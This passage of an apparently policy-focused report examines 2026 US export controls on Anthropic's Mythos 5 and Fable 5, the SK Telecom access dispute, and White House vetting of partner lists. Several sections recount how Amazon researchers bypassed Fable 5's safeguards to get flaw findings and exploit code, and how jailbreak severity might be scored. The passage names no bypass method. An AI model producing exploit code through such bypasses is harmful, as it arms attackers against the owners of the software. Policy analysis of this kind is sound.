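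WIRED's identification is still more likely to be right than wrong. SK Telecom was the only one of South Korea's three main carriers to have announced that it had access to Mythos. LG Uplus said it had never applied, and KT told NewsTomato that it had never been given access. A smaller telecoms company could in principle have been a member without announcing it, but WIRED named SK Telecom.

SK Telecom's denial and WIRED's account could also both be partly true. SK Telecom said that nobody had raised a problem with it, and NewsTomato did not report whether the company could still use Mythos. The White House dealt with Anthropic, which might have closed the account without giving the real reason. SK Telecom could then truthfully say that it had heard no complaint, though it would have been reckless to insist that it was not the carrier.

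SK Telecom's claim to have no ties to China is too strong, given the UNISK holding and the seven employees. NewsTomato reported the company as saying that its connection with China is not large, which is much easier to defend.

### Whether the case led to the export order

Albergotti (2026) published the first report of a link, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a day after the order. It cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti did not know which organisation it was or how it had gained access. The Post's story two days later seemed to supply the missing information, and Gizmodo read the two reports as describing the same episode.

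If Gizmodo is right, the allegation became less alarming as details came out. Albergotti had raised the possibility that the Chinese government had access to Mythos and could distil it. The organisation turned out to be a Korean carrier with a very small business in China, and Anthropic had removed it before the order.

The administration publicly gave a different explanation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that the government had been warned about a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls with the company.

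Anthropic's reply covers only the conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, so it does not contradict WIRED's report that the White House had asked for SK Telecom's removal some days earlier.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. If so, the letter did not mention China, but it did not explain the jailbreak either, and Anthropic had to infer from what officials had told it verbally that the jailbreak was the reason. The letter's omission of China is therefore weak evidence that China played no part.

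An article republished by Rep. Liccardo's office cites the Post as reporting that officials considered export controls over SK Telecom, then held off once Anthropic had revoked its access. According to Tom's Hardware, WIRED reported that the White House did not threaten controls when it asked for the company's removal. The accounts are compatible because officials can consider a measure without threatening it. Together they suggest that the SK Telecom problem had been settled, at least temporarily, before Amazon's warning arrived.

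The order would also have been a strange remedy for that problem. It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those working at Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the members Anthropic admitted in June had been given access to the earlier Mythos Preview. Officials worried about one carrier, or about the list it came from, could have demanded the full membership list and a veto over new members.

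Both sides had reasons to shape the story. A long-running concern about China makes the order look considered, rather than a quick response to one company's tip. Anthropic, which called the order a misunderstanding, benefits if the only issue was a minor jailbreak. Gizmodo also noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose story drew attention to Anthropic's conduct while Amazon's role was under scrutiny. His ownership is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but it does not show that he influenced the reporting.

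The jailbreak report was most likely the immediate cause of the order, and the SK Telecom case made officials more willing to act on it. The officials cited by the Post described the carrier as one of several failures that had made them lose trust in Anthropic. It is much less likely that SK Telecom's ties alone would have led to the order, because officials had the chance to impose controls over the carrier and didn't.

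### What happened to SK Telecom's access, and the Korean response

Anthropic did not publicly distance itself from SK Telecom. On 17 June it opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's science ministry, and it named SK Telecom among its local partners, according to Tom's Hardware. The Korean business outlet Edaily reported that Anthropic's representatives at the press conference declined to discuss SK Telecom or say whether Korean members of Glasswing had lost access. Naming SK Telecom as a partner so soon after cutting it off suggests that Anthropic removed it to satisfy the White House and did not want to end the relationship.

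The government lifted the export controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 came back more slowly. *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026) reports that the government cleared it for US organisations, a clearance that did not cover SK Telecom. The White House had removed SK Telecom before the export control order and separately from it, so lifting the order would not automatically have restored the company's access. Whether SK Telecom has since regained access to any Mythos model is not publicly clear.

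Korean officials reacted mainly to the wider loss of access. 서 (2026), in *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"*, reported that the science ministry said on 14 June, before the Post's story, that it was in contact with Anthropic to find out what the restrictions covered. The ministry was itself a Glasswing member and had its own access to protect. 최 (2026), in *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄…정부 "파악 중"*, reported that the order had cut off the Korean government and companies in the programme. A public quarrel with Washington over SK Telecom could have made it harder for the other Korean members to return.

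The episode also strengthened the case in South Korea for models that no foreign government can switch off. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for the country to develop its own foundation model and use its position in the chip industry as leverage. On 31 August Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice-chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, cited the June order and warned that controls on the best models could return at any time. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reported that Ha wanted South Korea to keep building its own AI but also called for a review of whether the national model project could narrow the gap with frontier models. Until that gap narrows, Korean companies that want the strongest tools for finding flaws in their software will depend on American developers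 and on how American officials view the companies' ties to China.

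## Export controls on foreign access to models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order covered far more people than any ownership test does. The department withdrew it after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. Export controls mostly cover goods and technical secrets that leave the United States, but a hosted model stays on its servers and only its answers are sent out.

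### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose.

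To require a licence from all exporters, BIS usually publishes a rule and gives the item a number on its public control list. To require one from a single company, it can send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to sign off on these letters (S&P Global, 2026). A letter is therefore much faster than a rule, but other companies can't learn from it what they must avoid.

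Under the "deemed export" rule, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled plans to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The law goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. American citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons. A company is a foreign person if it is incorporated outside the United States, so a Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in the United States is not one.

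### Why hosted access fits the law badly

The deemed export rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code. Users of a hosted model never see its weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat their access as a release. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It also concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

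By contrast, an employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the entry.

The government has two main ways to argue that hosted access is an export. One is that access amounts to release because users can distil the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is a good guide to how a court might read the rule, but distillation is probably the larger problem in practice, since Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese developers of it.

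The other argument, suggested by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the June order restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers could help someone develop.

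### Bills on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act is a bill that would give BIS clearer authority to regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Under the text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS could regulate such use if the commerce secretary decides that it could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill's wording could plausibly cover a hosted model. One cosponsor told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its definition of remote access covers any foreign person.

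The Senate version, which Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is narrower. It covers foreign actors who use rented cloud infrastructure to reach technology on the control list, according to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*. A Glasswing member rents no infrastructure when it queries Mythos, and the list no longer includes even model weights, so this version might not cover hosted models at all. IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, also considers the bill's definition of cloud services too narrow. By mid-November the bill had passed only the House, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Freshfields suggested in July that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

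The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". BIS has taken the same position in its opinions, which suggests that the bill would give the agency a new power rather than confirm one it already has.

BIS acted on rented chips without waiting for the bill. Under its November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies above a set amount of computing power and controls both where the chips go and how the data centre uses them. BIS can't easily do the same for a model hosted in an American data centre, because there is no shipment to license.

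### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, three days after it had released the two models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signed the order, an "is informed" letter that took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos, described the order as the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

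Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic received. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a senior White House official told Politico the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several calls with senior officials before the order. Anthropic therefore knew that officials objected to Fable 5's safeguards, though it may not have expected export controls.

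Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick cited two legal provisions in it:

- A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

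Section 744.22 is a poor basis for an order that also covered British and South Korean users. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses concerned him. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the government some factual basis for fearing such uses, but it found no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreign person. The section of the 2018 Act suits a worldwide order better, but the government would still have to show that hosted access is an export. The order was probably easiest to defend legally for Anthropic employees who handled the weights, and much harder to defend for customers.

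Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests, and offered Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Officials feared that anyone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would gain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

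Amazon researchers had found a bypass and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to David Sacks, Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler later denied that the order resulted from a phone call from Amazon. He told Congress that officials had acted on their own assessment of the danger of the model spreading. He added that such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

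Anthropic agreed that the bypass worked but considered it minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models it named could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it argued that the bypass had unlocked only work of that kind. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

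Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but other researchers could repeat it. It is good evidence that Amazon's results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have obtained by developing the bypass further. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the experts Kessler cited did not share the alarm of the officials behind the order. However, this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and Kessler did not tell Congress what they had found.

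The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two measures. It might score higher on ease of discovery, because Amazon's chief executive raised it with officials only two days after the release. His researchers may have had the model earlier, though.

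Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese developers were only months behind. Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, and argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that no model has withstood every jailbreak, so if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic had warned, Fable 5 may be too.

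An order restricting foreign access was an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same bypass. Officials had wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model. Export controls did not give them the power to cut off Americans' access directly, but the order had that effect because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American.

### What a nationality check would require

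Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time and was not allowed to wait until it could. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the withdrawn model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Even the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

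Developers can most easily check the citizenship or immigration status of their own staff in the United States, because employers there must already verify that people may work and so have records that separate citizens and permanent residents from people on visas. The developer would then have to cut off foreign employees' access to the model's weights, internal test versions and any automated tools that use them. This is feasible but very disruptive, because foreigners work on these models at all the major laboratories. Albergotti warned that applying such an order across the industry could make it illegal for laboratories to develop frontier models with their existing staff.

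Access controls are harder to apply to customers that employ both Americans and foreign nationals. For example, an American bank that uses Mythos 5 might have 40 security engineers, of whom 30 are US citizens or permanent residents, six are on work visas and four are Canadian citizens working in Toronto. The developer sees only the bank's account, so the bank would have to collect proof of status from all 40, exclude ten and replace any shared logins with individual ones.

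The bank would also have to account for software that calls the model automatically. A program that scans the bank's code every night uses a key that belongs to the bank, not to a person. If an engineer in Toronto can change the prompts the program sends, that engineer is arguably using the model. Sending the Toronto office a finished report is probably allowed, because the June order restricted the models, not their answers. But an American engineer who typed in questions for a Canadian colleague would defeat the purpose of the order, and the developer would see nothing unusual in its logs. A bank that responded by refusing to hire foreigners could break American law against discrimination by citizenship status.

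Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to companies that build it into products for their own users. A network address gives a user's rough location, but location did not determine who was allowed access. An American in Paris could use Fable 5, while a French visitor to New York could not. A driving licence can confirm someone's identity without proving citizenship. Every company in the chain would therefore need to collect a passport, green card or similar document, and either check it or trust the company below to have done so. A check that wrongly admitted one foreign user in a thousand would let in 100,000 out of 100 million.

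Limiting access to Americans was much harder for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could probably have limited Mythos 5 to named, verified Americans at its partner organisations, but it could not have done so within 90 minutes. Doing the same for Fable 5 would have been impractical without months of notice.

### The partial clearance and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". About 100 organisations regained access, according to Nextgov. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

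The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown. For Mythos 5, the government had in effect replaced a nationality rule with a list of approved organisations. An Indian engineer could use the model if employed by an approved American power company, but British engineers working for power companies in Britain could not. Officials evidently trusted approved organisations to supervise their own staff.

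The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations, so foreign partners still had no access to it even though the export controls had been lifted. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

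Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
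- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

All of these address the dispute over safeguards. They do not cover who owns a partner or which countries its staff come from, so they would not have helped officials judge a company like SK Telecom.

The government kept the power to act again. Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a developer's models, and that companies now know it could use them against anyone who avoids the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead define which technical features of a model concern it, then publish a control in a holding category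 for technologies not yet on the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence.

Uncertainty also harms customers. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. A power company that builds its security work around a restricted model has to plan for losing access without notice.

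### Nationality, ownership and removing one partner

The order, Anthropic's ownership rule and the removal of SK Telecom exclude quite different people.

| User | Ban on foreign nationals | Anthropic's ownership rule | Removing SK Telecom alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| British engineer at a British power company | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| SK Telecom | Barred | Allowed, on the published facts | Barred |
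| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| American subsidiary of a Chinese company | Its foreign staff are barred, but its American staff are not | Barred | Allowed |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa at an American bank | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| American employee who leaks findings | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on foreign nationals excludes about 96% of the world's population, most of whom have no connection with China. Unlike an ownership rule, it covers a Chinese citizen who works for a company without Chinese owners but whom Beijing could pressure through relatives. But it also bars Chinese critics of the Chinese government, and it misses American employees of an American subsidiary who take instructions from its Chinese parent company. An ownership rule covers that subsidiary without restricting most companies from allied countries.

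Removing one partner causes the least disruption, and a developer can do it within hours. It is the best response when officials have specific evidence against a company, because it does not punish anyone else. But it is a poor substitute for a rule, because it works only after someone has noticed a problem. It can also be unfair, since the company may never learn what the evidence was.

The government could have written a nationality rule covering only citizens of China and the other countries to which section 744.22 applies. This would have formally exempted British and Korean partners, but Anthropic would still have needed to know every user's nationality to enforce it, so the company would probably have shut the models off anyway. A rule based on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent avoids this problem, because a developer can check both once for each organisation. The Bureau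 of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses such a rule for chips. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, twelve days before the Anthropic order, clarified that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies are located.

For a partner programme, a rule based on each company's headquarters and parent would be a better starting point than one based on users' nationality, with limits on named users at the partners that worry officials most. Nationality checks make more sense for the few employees who can copy a model's weights, because the developer knows each of them and the deemed export rule fits their case best.

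## Government approval of partner lists

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who joined their partner programmes. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations before it expanded Project Glasswing, but no published rule required this. By the end of June, OpenAI was sending the government the names of companies it wanted in a preview and waiting for a response. Officials who objected to a foreign company's China ties could now keep it out before it used the model, even if the developer did not object.

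### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The change began with *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on the day Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. The order concerns "covered frontier models", AI models whose cyber capabilities reach a threshold that officials set through classified testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Because the tests are secret, developers can't determine on their own whether a model qualifies, and the law firm Latham & Watkins advised those whose models have strong cyber skills to expect to ask the government.

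The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although several news reports described them as a period before general release. If a developer used the whole period, officials would be the only outsiders with the model for 30 days. The trusted partners would get it next and the public last, and the order does not limit the time between those two releases.

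Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed the government 90 days. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. Trump had also withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

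The order's section on frontier models also has a clause stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only what agencies can create under that section. Another clause preserves their existing powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The first clause also does not stop officials from asking a developer to hold a model back.

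### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before the framework existed:

1. OpenAI showed the government the model's abilities for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June.
2. Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.
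3. OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback on it.
4. On 26 June OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
5. OpenAI planned to add more companies the following week, including some international partners.
6. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.
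7. On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, 13 days after the preview began.

Almost nothing is known about how officials judged the names. OpenAI's executives said they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI did not name the companies in its announcement. Its plan to add international partners suggests that the government had not ruled out all foreign companies this time, as it had in the order of 12 June. It is unclear whether any international partners joined before the general release.

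Even OpenAI's descriptions of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote in its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But The Information reported that Altman had told staff in a memo the day before that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo probably better reflects what OpenAI believed, because Altman was explaining a delay to his own employees, while officials were an obvious audience for the announcement. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reported that customers needed government clearance to use the model.

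A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI gave a milder assessment, saying that Sol, the most powerful version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI cited both the remaining uncertainty and the government's request as reasons for caution in releasing the model in phases.

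OpenAI complied with the procedure but argued that government control of access should not become the "long-term default" because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The company had a commercial interest in selling the model widely, but restricting access does hurt defenders, since the companies left out also have software to patch.

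### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order had called for. Its job is to gather reports of software flaws from government and industry, confirm them, and coordinate the order in which organisations fix them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them. The administration did not say which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Officials also did not name the infrastructure companies taking part, so outsiders cannot tell whether any are foreign.

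Some people in the industry expected Gold Eagle to do much more. One person told CNBC that it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new AI models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The article also cites a source who said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases, which left Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

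The order does not give the clearinghouse this role. Its clearinghouse provisions cover only finding and fixing flaws, and a separate section covers the joint selection of partners. Officials could still use the same staff or membership list for both, but CNBC's account of Gold Eagle's role comes from a single unnamed person. The evidence is stronger that officials wanted control over partner lists, whichever office exercised it.

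### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies the next day, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

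Most public information about the framework comes from people who told Axios about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but clearly defines neither term. During the 30-day review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part, so no single office would be responsible for the result. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

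The June order's definition depends only on cyber capabilities, whereas "national security risks" in this one could also include, for example, help with biological weapons. The framework may therefore cover some models that the order does not. But it leaves out every open model, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported this exemption. A partner list would be pointless for such a model after its release, because a company that officials had rejected could download it.

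### Confusion over who qualifies

Axios reported in August that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner and whether any foreign government could qualify. Companies were still unsure in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Smaller developers and those with open models had even less information because the White House had largely left them out of its August meetings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

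The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, ten weeks after its completion. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic unresolved questions, including which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is very important for a programme like Glasswing, whose members include a South Korean ministry.

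Later releases reveal little about how officials have used the framework. OpenAI has since offered two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, through its developer platform, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. This suggests the GPT-5.6 restrictions did not become a lasting barrier to OpenAI's releases, but it does not show whether officials tested the new models or reviewed a partner list first. In October Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model only to selected users, but developers can restrict models for their own reasons, so this does not show that the government chose the users. The June order has no expiry date, so its voluntary process is still the starting point for a developer planning a restricted release in December.

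### Whether approval is voluntary

The White House and people in the industry describe the government's role very differently.

| Decision | White House account | Industry accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined the GPT-5.6 preview | Companies alone decide the scope of a release | Altman told staff that the government was approving each customer |
| When GPT-5.6 went on general release | The government neither requires nor grants permission | A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light |
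| Who joins future programmes | Any testing or meeting with officials is voluntary | A source told CNBC that developers would need explicit approval for their partners |

The White House's account of the law is accurate for GPT-5.6. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI complied with a nonbinding request, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, and called its cooperation voluntary. In a June fact sheet on the order, the administration had also said it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

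But OpenAI received the request about two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it could reasonably fear the same treatment if it refused. OpenAI described the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a refusal to delay the general release. A&O Shearman had similarly warned that the voluntary framework might be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

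Critics called the arrangement a licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described it as an "informal" one without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Quartz (2026) wrote that the June order had invited companies to let officials check their models, whereas GPT-5.6 ended up with a list of users the government had vetted.

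Approval was therefore compulsory in practice for the GPT-5.6 preview, although no law required it. It is less clear whether approval is still compulsory. An unnamed source predicted in July that every future list would need approval, but the framework was not yet complete, and OpenAI's later releases do not settle the question.

### Foreign ownership, reasons and appeals

The June order sets no criterion on foreign ownership or China ties and does not mention China. A&O Shearman found no criteria of any kind for choosing trusted partners. The order's only guidance is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It does not specify whether infrastructure outside the United States counts, which a British or South Korean carrier would need to know before applying. Axios' account of the framework does not include an ownership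 test either.

Officials may still privately apply a standard for foreign ownership or China ties. They objected to SK Telecom's alleged China ties without publishing any such standard, and nothing in the order would prevent them from doing the same to a company on a future list. They could use a majority-ownership test, count the business of every company in the same group, or decide case by case. A developer might learn that a partner is unacceptable only when officials remove it from the list.

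The order gives an excluded company no right to learn the reason. It sets up no appeal and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. That clause does not remove rights under other laws, so a company might still be able to sue, but it would first have to know that officials had rejected it. In the GPT-5.6 preview, the government gave its feedback to OpenAI, and a proposed customer might have heard only that it was not in the first group. Roytburg and Nolan reported critics' fears that a system without published criteria or appeals would let officials discriminate between companies.

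The foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) tests for defence contractors are much clearer than the approval process for early access to AI models, because a contractor can read the factors in advance and negotiate protective measures. Foreign companies that want early access to a model have no comparable list.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The White House declined to comment on its plan to keep the framework private, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but there are some good reasons for secrecy. If officials published the threshold for a covered model, a developer could tune its model to score just below it. Publishing detailed tests could help attackers by showing them which skills officials fear most. A Chinese investor who knew the exact ownership limits could more easily evade them, perhaps by selling a few shares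 or replacing a board seat with an informal understanding. Officials may also have intelligence about a company that they can't reveal without exposing the source.

In a letter on 9 September, a coalition of 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that the public should know the rules when officials gain the power to deny or restrict its access to such important technology. They also warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and said Congress needed to read it while drafting its own AI rules. The Next Web similarly objected that companies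 cannot publicly evaluate or challenge a review with secret tests and thresholds.

Secrecy also makes it harder for foreign companies to reduce the risks that worry officials. G42 dropped its Chinese hardware suppliers after the Biden administration made its objections clear. Varnholm Power, the invented electricity company with a Chinese state shareholder, could try to persuade that shareholder to give up its veto over dismissing executives, but it has little reason to try unless it knows that officials object to the veto.

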